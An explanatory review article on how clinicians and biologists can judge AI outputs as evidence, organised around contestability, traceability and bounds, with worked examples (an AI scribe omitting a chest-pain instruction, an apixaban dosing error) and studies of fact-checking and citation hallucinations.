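# Contestable, Traceable and Bounded: Judging AI Outputs as Evidence in Medicine and Biology

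## What it means to use an AI output as evidence

Clinicians and biologists increasingly use AI systems to draft clinic notes, recommend treatments, predict protein shapes and propose experiments. An AI output is anything an AI system returns that a person or another system could act on. Acting on an output usually means treating it as evidence that something is true. Researchers in medicine, biology, law and regulation have proposed conditions for doing so, and three of these conditions make up the principle described here. An output should be contestable, meaning that people can effectively challenge it; traceable, meaning that people can follow its claims back to their sources; and bounded, meaning that it comes with limits on what it may support.

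### A note with a missing instruction

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check and sign. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe's note that omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if the patient's chest pain returned. Every sentence in the note may be accurate, and the omission has not yet caused harm because the patient heard the instruction.

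Suppose the pain comes back a week later, the patient phones the practice, and a different doctor relies on the note. That doctor has no sign that a colleague thought returning pain would be an emergency. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, a review of research on advice about when to seek further help, which doctors call safety-netting advice, found support for the idea that a detailed enough record lets later clinicians know what their colleagues discussed and decided. The patient may not be able to supply the missing advice. Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, looked at 55 recorded calls in which an English GP had given safety-netting advice. Only 38 of the patients correctly remembered getting any. If the patient comes to harm, lawyers may also read the note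 as a record of what the doctor said.

Commercial scribes do make errors of this kind. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Ten of their 618 verified findings were urgent warnings that the scribe had turned into routine follow-up. In one consultation, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason for urgent contact, but the scribe attached it to the instruction about booking an appointment. The ten findings came from four consultations, so they show that the error happens but are weak evidence of how often. No real patients took part, so the study did not measure harm.

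### Output, claim and evidence

The note is an output. It contains claims, which are statements that are either true or false. A reviewer can split these into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. "Started aspirin 75 mg daily, review in two weeks" contains at least three atomic facts: the drug, its dose and the date of the review.

Evidence is information that someone uses to raise or lower their confidence in a claim on which a decision depends. The same document can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. *Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations* (Edwards, Bennett-Britton and colleagues, 2021) compared 295 recorded consultations with the records the GPs wrote afterwards. The GPs gave safety-netting advice aloud in 192 of the consultations, or 65%. Of the 94 records that contained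 such advice, 90 came from consultations where the GP had given it, so finding the advice in a record raises confidence that it was given from 65% to 96%. The other 201 records contained no advice, but the GP had given it in 102 of those consultations. Its absence from a record therefore lowers confidence only from 65% to 51%.

Human doctors wrote those notes, so the numbers do not apply to AI scribes. With a scribe, even the presence of a statement is less reassuring, because Fox and colleagues classed 181 of their findings as additions and 143 as omissions. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A later doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

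An output can also make a true claim without giving good evidence for it. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that interpreted a DNA variant in a region linked to LDL cholesterol. The agent named SORT1 as the gene responsible. Experiments had already established this, so anyone who graded only the final answer would have marked it correct. However, the agent cited a score from AlphaGenome, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA sequence, and AlphaGenome had scored two other genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1, higher. The agent also reported that SORT1 activity goes down, but experiments show that it goes up.

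Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, propose building this distinction into the software, so that a system returns an answer together with separate evidence for checking it. Verification means comparing a claim with a source, record or experiment that does not depend on the model that made the claim, so asking the model to think again does not qualify. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten language models on written medical cases, in which asking "Are you sure?" reduced overall diagnostic accuracy because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

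### Why a paragraph is harder to check than a risk score

Surgeons have long used calculators that estimate the risk of an operation. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of the American College of Surgeons' NSQIP calculator, which was developed with data on 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. It uses 21 facts known before surgery to predict outcomes such as death and complications. The data included what happened to each patient, so the developers could compare every prediction with the result. If the calculator gives a thousand patients a 10% risk of a complication, about a hundred of them should have one, and anyone with the records can check how many did.

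Some tasks have no recorded outcome, but experts can still agree on an answer. For a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, at least seven ophthalmologists voted on each validation image, which gave the developers one label per image to test against.

A visit note offers neither kind of check. Many different paragraphs would be good notes of the same consultation, so a reviewer has to read the transcript and decide what mattered. Omissions are especially hard to spot because they leave no wrong sentence in the note. The number of notes judged faulty also depends heavily on who reviews them and how. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard their AI reviewers applied, the share of sampled notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

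One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week, far more than clinicians can review. Developers therefore use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an output, often with points. They also use AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output against written criteria. A rubric for visit notes might cover accuracy, completeness and tone. If it has no item for follow-up instructions, the chest-pain note can pass with a good score.

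Anyone relying on such a check should ask for its sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs it detects. If 20 notes lack an emergency instruction and an LLM judge flags 12 of them, its sensitivity for that fault is 60%. Real judges may do worse, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found them close to chance at spotting omissions.

### What an authoritative appearance does

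Branda and Ciccozzi (2026), in *The comfort of automation*, list four norms that normally govern scientific knowledge:

- Scientists rely on observable evidence and on criteria for what counts as justification.
- They accept that any result may be wrong, and deal with uncertainty explicitly.
- Other people check the work, for example through peer review, replication or comparison with independent data.
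- Readers can trace the data, methods and assumptions.

They worry that these norms weaken once an AI system sits permanently between the evidence and the decision. The output looks authoritative, so people have less reason to check it and may lose the ability to. They cite protein design, where laboratories use predicted structures to decide which molecules to make and test. When researchers deliberately altered binding sites so that a molecule could not physically attach, models still returned structures that looked correct, so a biologist judging by appearance would have no reason to doubt them.

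Their article is a viewpoint with no new data. The best-tested part of the argument is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It causes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong suggestion. A doctor who signs the chest-pain note without noticing the gap makes an error of omission. For errors of commission, Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

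This is also why a model's accuracy figures are not enough to decide whether people should rely on it. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, the same recommendation may help a clinician deliberate or lead them to settle on a diagnosis too early, depending on when it arrives and how the system frames it.

### Contestable, traceable and bounded

An output is **contestable** when a person affected by it or responsible for it has the information needed to challenge it effectively, and someone is obliged to respond. Suppose the patient reads the chest-pain note online and sees that the emergency instruction is missing. The note is contestable if the practice has kept the transcript and a named clinician has to answer the complaint.

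In a laboratory, the challenger is more likely to be a colleague. *Symposium* (2026) describes a shared record of the work that AI agents do for a research community, which readers can use to reject a result, redo the analysis or follow the citations. The record provides the information for a challenge, but the laboratory still has to decide who must reply. A challenge can also concern the system's objective. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* includes the right to question that objective, since a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favor different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's.

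An output is **traceable** when people can follow its claims back to the sources, data, model version and human decisions that produced them. They do this using its provenance, the record of where each claim came from and what people or programs did to it. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* gives the example of a patient who brings in an AI summary with the conclusion that "blood pressure control has worsened." Before changing the treatment, the doctor needs to know whether this conclusion is based on validated home measurements, a wearable's estimates or a trend inferred from incomplete data, and which dates it covers.

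The SORT1 answer is the laboratory case. Its claim was traceable to AlphaGenome's scores, and tracing it exposed the mismatch, which the agent's citation alone did not do. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) also distinguishes support that a reviewer can inspect from a displayed citation or a model-written explanation.

Even if every sentence in the chest-pain note linked correctly to the recording, the links would not reveal a sentence missing from the note. For generative tools, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* therefore counts knowing what the system may have omitted or reformulated as part of traceability. Somebody also has to start from the recording and check what the note left out.

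An output is **bounded** when it has stated limits on the question, population, confidence and action it may support. Those limits depend on its context of use, meaning the specific question, setting and role for which people will rely on it. The surgical calculator estimates particular outcomes for patients who are considering an operation. An estimated 10% risk of complications is not enough to decide whether to operate, and it cannot be used to estimate the risk of chest pain in someone who is not having surgery.

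For biological models, Cai and colleagues call the equivalent limit a knowledge boundary, the range of inputs, tasks and conditions over which a model's outputs are reliable. AlphaFold2 predicts many protein structures with near-experimental accuracy, but it largely fails to predict the damage from single mutations that destabilize a protein. A biologist can reasonably use its predicted structure of the normal protein to plan an experiment, but a normal-looking prediction for the mutated protein is poor evidence that the mutation is harmless.

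### One property without the other two

It's easy to assume that an output with one of these properties has the others. Three invented cases show otherwise.

A hospital's AI system writes to a patient: "You reported no chest pain this month, so you do not need a cardiology appointment." The letter is contestable because the patient knows the claim about chest pain is false and, if the patient calls, a nurse must reconsider the case within two days. But it is not traceable, because the hospital kept no record of the data or the model version, and it is not bounded, because nobody has stated which patients the system suits.

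An AI agent in a cancer laboratory concludes that a gene causes drug resistance. It has logged every dataset, line of code and human approval, so the conclusion is fully traceable. But the log doesn't show that all the data came from one cell line, in one dish, at one dose, or what conclusions such data can support. When an outside scientist objects, no one is responsible for answering.

The label on a commercial heart-risk score says that it estimates ten-year risk for adults aged 40 to 75 with no known heart disease, gives a margin of error, and warns against using the score as the sole basis for treatment. These limits make the score bounded. It is not traceable, because the company does not disclose the inputs or model version behind a given score, or contestable, because neither patients nor doctors can get a score reviewed.

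In practice, the properties help each other. The patient in the first case could object only because the letter happened to contain a fact about her own life. If the error had been in a blood test she never saw, she would have needed a trace to find it.

### Separate origins

Contestability comes largely from data protection law and medical ethics. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone. When a human decides with the help of AI, organizations should explain to the affected person how and why the human reached that judgment, according to *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) extends the idea to anyone affected by an AI output, saying they should have the chance to question it and correct errors. In medical ethics,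 Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest AI diagnoses.

Scientists practised traceability long before AI by keeping records that let others reconstruct their work. *TRACE* (2026) extends this practice to research with AI agents. The research team records what the agents produce and checks it against the data, the cited paper or the analysis plan rather than against the AI's own account. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare) takes a similar approach in medicine, combining evidence-based practice with data provenance.

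The idea of bounds comes from regulation and diagnostic testing. A diagnostic test's accuracy is known only for a particular condition, kind of patient and reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug regulation follows similar logic. As Branda and Ciccozzi summarize it, a company defines the question, specifies the context of use, assesses the model's risk and then validates its credibility for that context. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international guideline for AI in healthcare, likewise recommends a leaflet that states a tool's intended use and risks, along with calibrated estimates of uncertainty.

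No single founding text appears to set out the three properties together, so the principle is best understood as a combination of these separate literatures. The closest match is *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026), which builds a framework on evidence, supervision and staged autonomy. It draws on the science of measurement, comparing the evidence trail to an instrument's traceability to reference standards and the zone of safe use to the instrument's operating range. Two of its principles correspond fairly well to traceability and bounds. Supervision corresponds less closely to contestability, because a supervising doctor could approve the chest-pain note without the patient having a way to object.

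## The questions to ask before acting on an output

A clinician or biologist who receives an AI output must decide whether to act on it, check it further or set it aside. Several research groups have published questions to ask at this point. Their frameworks use different terms but overlap enough to combine into one list.

### Six questions from bioscience

Traceable Trust, a framework for bioscience that Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, asks:

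- What evidence supports the output?
- What capability does someone claim for the system?
- How much agency have people delegated to it?
- What threshold authorizes action?
- Who can override it?
- How do outcomes inform later decisions?

The question about evidence matters because a correct output can rest on poor evidence, as the SORT1 answer did. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small language models decide whether published abstracts support a scientific claim and cite the sentences that determined the verdict. One claim was that reactive oxygen species activate a protein called FoxO3a when neurons die. In one run, Google's Gemma 3 4B cited a sentence about oxygen species and autophagy, the process cells use to recycle their own parts. In another run, with slightly corrupted search scores, it cited a sentence about sensing the size of microbes.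 Neither sentence supports the claim, but the model reached the correct verdict both times. Anyone relying on such a verdict needs to read the cited sentence as well.

Capability and agency are easy to confuse. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a model can be good enough to propose an experiment without having permission to run it, while a laboratory robot can run a fixed protocol without choosing the research question. Permission should therefore apply to a particular action in a particular setting, and working well in one laboratory is not enough to justify the same permission in another.

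*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an example of delegated agency in which an AI agent runs measurements in an automated laboratory. A person approves each measurement campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and budget. Within those limits, the agent can submit samples, analyze results and repeat failed measurements. It cannot approve its own campaign, exceed the budget, delete records or alter the log of its actions. People can abandon a campaign partway through, but the instrument still finishes and records any measurement already running.

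A threshold is how strong the evidence must be before someone may act on it, and in some fields it is a number. People should set it before they see the output, because a persuasive answer can make weak evidence look sufficient.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes one override test for health institutions buying a system. Can a patient or clinician require human review before the system's output takes clinical effect? If they can't, the institution should not deploy the system, however well it performs.

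Learning from outcomes can require resetting an agent as well as correcting the file it read. Yi and colleagues had an agent choose which compounds to test for blocking hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Numerical faults in the predictions changed 39 of the agent's decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it reversed none of these changes. The researchers reversed all 39 by restoring the agent to its state before it read the file and then giving it certified scores.

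### Who answers, and what follows a bad answer

Asking a question achieves little if nobody has to answer it or if a bad answer has no consequences. Four other frameworks from 2026 handle this differently. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) treats trust as a professional contract in which a vendor makes three promises and a health system checks whether the product meets them. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Eren Akgün and Akgün, 2026) sets four conditions for trusting a language model's output.

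Luechtefeld and Hartung (2026), in *Evidence-based AI*, propose an "Evidence-based Agent Stack" for toxicology and regulatory science. It divides an evidence review among nine AI agents, and each must produce records that people can inspect. Zabolotnii and colleagues borrow from the science of measurement and let a system do more only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

| Framework | Main questions | Who answers | What follows a bad answer |
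|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly: three promises | Do the stated probabilities match what happens? Does the system work for each group of patients it is meant for? Does it signal uncertainty on unfamiliar cases? | The vendor supplies evidence. The health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it yearly and after changes to the model or patients. | The responsible parties recalibrate or retrain the model, exclude a patient group or suspend the system. |
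| Eren Akgün and Akgün: four conditions | Can someone check the output against a known source? Does oversight match the clinical risk? Has anyone assessed the harm from an error? Can people reverse the decision? | The hospital classifies outputs and is accountable for verification. Clinicians carry it out. | Stricter checks apply. Hospitals that cannot provide them use AI only for drafts and reminders. |
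| Luechtefeld and Hartung: Evidence-based Agent Stack | Did the team fix the protocol before selecting studies? Does each extracted fact link to a passage? Are versions and uncertainties on record? | Each agent produces its own records. Human experts settle conflicts and sign off. | The next step does not start, or a person takes over the unresolved case. |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues: measurement science | Can someone trace the output to its evidence? Did the system use the right patient information? Does it stay within its permitted actions? | Developers and healthcare organizations measure performance. Clinicians review risky cases. | The system gains no further autonomy. Doubtful cases go to a stronger model and then, if necessary, to a person. |

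Kelly's promises suit models that return probabilities. The worked example is PrISM, a prototype that screens patients referred to Denmark's national online mental health service. In data from 1,068 past patients, its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 4% on average. When the data contained more errors, the model's uncertainty score rose, so a clinic could set a cutoff above which a clinician takes the case. Kelly helped develop PrISM, and the example does not test whether the contract improves a hospital's decisions. Many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital must decide what counts as a broken promise.

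For text, such as a drafted note, Eren Akgün and Akgün propose four tiers, each with its own check:

- A clinician reviews a draft, such as a referral letter, before sending it.
- A reminder, such as a prompt about an overdue bone scan, needs a traceable source and a log of whether the clinician acted on it.
- For a suggestion, such as a list of possible diagnoses, the clinician validates it independently and writes down why they accepted or rejected it.
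- An evidence claim, such as a statement that two drugs must not be combined, needs a citation to primary evidence and a formal audit.

If a drafting tool starts to suggest diagnoses, the stricter rules apply to the whole interaction.

A weakness of the tiers is that the chest-pain note with the missing emergency instruction would get the lightest check because it is a draft, even though the omission could kill someone. The separate condition about harm would help only if the person assessing what could go wrong thought of omissions. This is a reason to base the depth of checking on the consequences of an error as well as the type of text.

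Software can enforce many of Luechtefeld and Hartung's 14 controls. It can confirm that the protocol was timestamped before the first screening decision, or that at least 95% of extracted numbers link to a source passage. If a study does not give a value, the agent must write "not reported" instead of estimating it. But Gemma's irrelevant citations would pass a check for links alone, so someone still has to compare each atomic fact with its passage.

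Zabolotnii and colleagues define three levels of autonomy. A system starts by flagging problems, may then make recommendations that people review, and may eventually take limited actions under supervision. They also propose 16 measures for judging whether the whole arrangement works, including the override rate, which is the share of outputs that human reviewers change. A low rate could mean that the outputs are good or that reviewers approve them without reading them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that careful review and rubber-stamping look the same in a log that contains only "accept" and "reject".

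### One ordered list

The following list combines the frameworks. It starts with consequences because they determine how much effort the later questions deserve.

1. Consequences: What will someone do because of this output? What happens if it is wrong, and can they undo it?
2. Provenance: Which sources, data and model version produced it? Are they current and about the right patient or organism?
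3. Verification: Do the sources support the claim? What check has someone made that does not depend on the model?
4. Limits: Has anyone tested the system on cases like this one? How uncertain is the output, and how much certainty does the action require?
5. Authority: Who may take this action? Who can stop or reverse it, and will they find out in time?
6. Follow-up: What result will someone record, by when, and who must respond if it is bad?

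A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't necessarily make the output useless. An untraceable suggestion may still be a good reason to look something up, but it should not justify a prescription.

The verification question is about what someone has done to check the output, because people may not check even when they can. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking.

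Provenance also matters after people have acted on an output. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* describes an error in how software mapped medical codes for QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator. Clinicians had to review patients who had been wrongly scored over seven years. A record of which software version produced each score makes such patients much easier to find.

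### A microbial strain to test

Suppose a laboratory wants bacteria that produce more lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. An AI agent recommends one of the 40 *E. coli* strains in the laboratory's freezer and cites a paper that reports a high yield.

Testing the strain takes two days and a small amount of growth medium, and if the strain performs badly, the researcher discards the culture. A few minutes of checking the output is therefore enough, provided the laboratory already has clearance to handle the strain. A strain that could infect people would need a biosafety review first, even if the test were quick and used few materials.

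The researcher opens the paper and confirms that it covers the same strain. The yield came from cells grown in a rich medium, but the researcher's laboratory uses a cheaper one. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a proposal is not a biological response, and a result in one context does not automatically transfer to another. The recommendation justifies a test, but it is weak evidence that the strain will do well in the cheaper medium.

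Here the experiment is the main way to verify the recommendation. The researcher grows three cultures of the recommended strain beside three of the laboratory's current best strain, all in the cheaper medium. The agent may schedule the measurements once a person has approved the strains and the budget, and that person can cancel the run. The researcher records the yield and the medium even if the strain fails, because otherwise the agent may recommend it again for the same reason.

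Suppose the strain performs best in the comparison and the company considers using it in a 10,000-liter fermenter. The recommendation is the same, but a mistake could now waste months of production. Before committing, the company should sequence the strain to confirm its identity, have a second person repeat the comparison, and check that the strain maintains its yield over many generations and in a larger vessel.

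### A treatment suggestion

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. An AI system recommends apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 5 mg twice a day, and cites a guideline.

Her doctor can change the dose tomorrow but can't undo a major bleed or a stroke, so the doctor should go through the whole list before the patient takes the first tablet. Delay is also risky because she is unprotected until treatment starts, so the checks should be quick and focus on the errors that matter most.

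Checking the output's provenance shows that the system took her weight, 64 kg, from a note written two years ago. She now weighs 58 kg. For atrial fibrillation, apixaban's label recommends 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. She meets the first two, so the suggested dose is twice the recommended one.

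The cited guideline supports the choice of drug but does not mention her dose. To verify the rest, the doctor reads the label, orders a kidney test, and asks about past bleeding and other medicines. A second language model would be a poor substitute for these checks, since it might accept the weight in the same old note. Eren Akgün and Akgün cite a test in which 20 language models accepted false medical information 31.7% of the time. The figure rose to 46.1% when the false claims were written in the style of hospital discharge notes.

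The doctor also needs to know whether anyone has tested the system's dosing advice in people over 80. If not, the output is still a useful prompt to consider a blood thinner, but the doctor should work out the dose independently. The system may draft the prescription, but only the doctor may issue it. The patient can refuse, and the pharmacist can withhold the drug and call the doctor.

For follow-up, the doctor books another kidney test and tells the patient which signs of bleeding to report. Someone must also correct the weight. The hERG experiment suggests that changing one field may not be enough if the assistant has already copied "64 kg" into a summary it will read again.

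### What researchers have tested

None of the four frameworks in the table has been tested to see whether it improves outcomes for patients or research. Kelly's article is a viewpoint, and Luechtefeld and Hartung's is a perspective. Eren Akgün and Akgün describe their framework as proposals that need testing before hospitals adopt them. Zabolotnii and colleagues offer their measures for later validation and do not set acceptable values. The combined list draws on all of them and is also untested. Lu and colleagues illustrate Traceable Trust with three case studies. Case studies can show that people can answer the questions, but measuring a benefit requires comparing decisions made with and without the questions.

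Eren Akgün and Akgün use the term "epistemic placebo" for oversight that looks compliant on paper but lacks a competent reviewer, a defined process, enforceable consequences or an auditable record. They specify results that would count against their ideas. In one proposed experiment, clinicians would receive AI outputs labeled "certified" or "uncertified," some of them containing false information. The researchers predict that the certified label would make clinicians rely too much on the false outputs. If it does not, they say, the concept of an epistemic placebo has no empirical content.

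The experiments by Yi and colleagues provide some evidence for asking individual questions, particularly those about sources and corrections. The experiments tested software agents under controlled conditions, so they do not show how much harm the questions would prevent in a clinic.

### The risk of paperwork

Critics object that people will fill in such lists without doing the work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that AI documentation can become "expensive but meaningless rituals," and argues that its usefulness needs to be tested where people use it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners share this concern, that it is unclear who owns the documents, and that they are hard to keep current as models change. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the fact sheets that vendors complete for public-sector buyers, concludes that documents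 alone do not provide governance.

Medicine had good data on this problem before the current AI systems. Doctors in nine Dutch hospitals used a seven-item checklist when prescribing intravenous antibiotics. *The antibiotic checklist* (van Daalen, Hulscher and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,207 checklists with patients' records. Doctors had answered "yes" 5,020 times, but in 1,628 of those cases (32%), the records indicated that they had not done what they ticked. On the item about following the local antibiotic guideline, 540 of 1,023 "yes" answers (53%) did not match the records. Some mismatches were harmless because the item did not apply to the patient, but 999 of the 1,628 were missed opportunities.

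In the wider trial, the checklist led to more appropriate antibiotic use but not to shorter hospital stays. However, patients whose doctors had both ticked and done at least five items stayed roughly four to six days, compared with eight to eleven days for those with one or none. This does not prove that the items caused the difference, since one of them was switching from a drip to tablets, which doctors can do sooner when a patient is already recovering.

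The usual reply to the objection is that checks should be proportionate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes. It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and requiring less approval as an agent proves reliable. Luechtefeld and Hartung would loosen their thresholds for low-risk exploration and keep them strict for regulatory decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), an untested framework, suggests that mostly autonomous work may be more appropriate than elaborate collaboration for low-risk tasks that are easy to verify.

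Proportionality reduces the burden, but people can still answer the remaining questions dishonestly. The Dutch checklist had only seven items, and doctors still ticked things they had not done. A short record can also omit what matters. For clinics with few resources, Eren Akgün and Akgün suggest a minimum log that marks each output as "reviewed" or "not reviewed." This log doesn't show what the reviewer decided, so it comes close to the placebo they warn about.

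One remedy is to ask for information that is hard to supply without doing the check, such as "Weight today: 58 kg" instead of a tick beside "weight confirmed." Another is random spot audits, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to discourage hollow compliance. A hospital could pick a few approved treatment suggestions each month, compare the recorded answers with the patients' charts, and ask the reviewers about any mismatch.

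## Tracing an output to its sources

A drafted treatment plan can contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, so it isn't very useful to ask whether the plan as a whole has support. The usual method is to check each atomic fact separately. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, built software that does this for medical questions, with clinical guidelines as the trusted source. The procedure has five steps, which people can also follow by hand:

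1. Split the output into atomic facts.
2. Search the trusted source for the passages most relevant to each fact.
3. Decide whether those passages support the fact, contradict it or do neither.
4. Correct or remove each fact that fails, and check the new wording in the same way.
5. Keep a record of every fact, passage, verdict and change.

"Neither" has to be a separate verdict because a claim can be false even if no passage contradicts it. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials and compared its answers with a database of trial results. When the model saw only a trial's title, the database contradicted 31% of its answers and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 29%. The researchers suspected that many of these were false too. When the model saw a curated summary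 of the trial, the figures fell to 0.3% and 2%. Giving a model a good source before it answers can therefore save much of the work of correcting it.

### A treatment answer, fact by fact

Suppose a GP in England asks an AI system how to treat a bladder infection, and it replies: "Your patient is 34 and not pregnant. Give nitrofurantoin, 100 mg slow-release, twice a day for seven days. The drug is suitable whatever her kidney function." The GP, or a program, compares each claim with the English guideline.

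| Atomic fact | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She is 34 and not pregnant. | The guideline cannot settle this. Her record gives her age, and she confirms that she is not pregnant. | Supported |
| Nitrofurantoin is a recommended drug. | It is a first choice for women who are not pregnant. | Supported |
| The dose is 100 mg slow-release, twice a day. | The same dose. | Supported |
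| Treatment lasts seven days. | Three days for women who are not pregnant. Seven days for pregnant women and for men. | Contradicted |
| The drug is suitable whatever her kidney function. | Only if her eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is at least 45. | Contradicted |

The corrected answer is "Give nitrofurantoin, 100 mg slow-release, twice a day for three days, provided her eGFR is at least 45." It then goes through the same check, because a correction can introduce a new error.

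The mistake about seven days would be easy to miss, because a search for the drug, dose and duration would find a sentence that matches all three in the part of the guideline about men or pregnant women. The checker has to read enough of the page to see which patients the passage covers.

Facts about the patient also need a different source from facts about the drug. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested a similar procedure that labels patient facts "unverifiable" and leaves them alone to avoid wrongly flagging them. That is sensible, but somebody still has to compare those facts with the patient's record. This kind of procedure would have missed the two-year-old weight measurement that led to the wrong apixaban dose.

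### How well fact-by-fact checking works

Vladika and colleagues had medical experts compare answers before and after checking. Checking improved 40% of the answers about real cancer cases and 12% and 20% of the answers to two sets of guideline questions. It often caught wrong drug doses and confusions between treatments. It made 2% to 6% of answers worse, sometimes because the search returned a less relevant passage. The paper puts the maximum share of hallucinations detected at 50% in its abstract and 80% in its discussion, so the method's sensitivity is uncertain.

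Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory, then used a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each claim with European guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini initially flagged as contradicting the guidelines, and a practicing doctor confirmed the ones they judged to be real errors. Only 284 (47%) of the flagged claims were real errors. In 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guideline and GPT-4.1-mini was wrong.

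False alarms matter because the software rewrites whatever it flags. Of the 49 genuine errors it still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from its own corrections. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the errors the researchers eventually confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two cents per question, so running the check three times is an easy improvement.

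The researchers report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. The doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, with an uncertainty range of 0.7% to 6.7%. Each answer has about seven accepted claims, so this is roughly one wrong claim for every four answers. All five wrong claims were nearly right, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline gives 170.

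### Sources that do not exist

A model can invent the source it cites. This is the easiest citation failure to detect, because software can look up every reference in scholarly databases. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models this way.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web links from ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links led to no page and had no archived copy, which suggests that the pages never existed. In a separate test on expert questions, medicine was one of the worst fields. In medicine, 17.4% of links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although some of those pages had once existed. When these three models could use a link-checking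 tool, fewer than 1% of the links in their answers were confirmed dead. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, often because a site blocked it. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Invented references also get past human authors and editors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and measured how much the share they couldn't match to any real work had grown since before ChatGPT. In PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical journal articles, the increase had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. At about 51 references per article, that is about one invented reference for every seven articles. Of the invented references in biology preprints that were later published, 85.3% remained in the journal versions.

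### Sources that do not support the claim

AI outputs appear to cite real sources that don't support their claims much more often than they cite invented sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews that Google showed above its search results for medical questions. The researchers could compare 12,175 statements with a cited page, and the page did not support 52.9% of them. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims without a citation. An AI model judged whether each page supported the statement, so the 52.9% figure is less certain than the sample size suggests.

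How many citations pass a check also depends on whether partial support counts. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims that had them, depending on the model. Most of the rest were partly supported, for example by a quotation that covered the drug but not the dose, and outright contradictions were rare. *Med-V1* (2026), by contrast, counts a citation as adequate if it supports even part of the claim. Both rules are defensible, but a clinician who needs the dose can't use a citation that covers only the drug.

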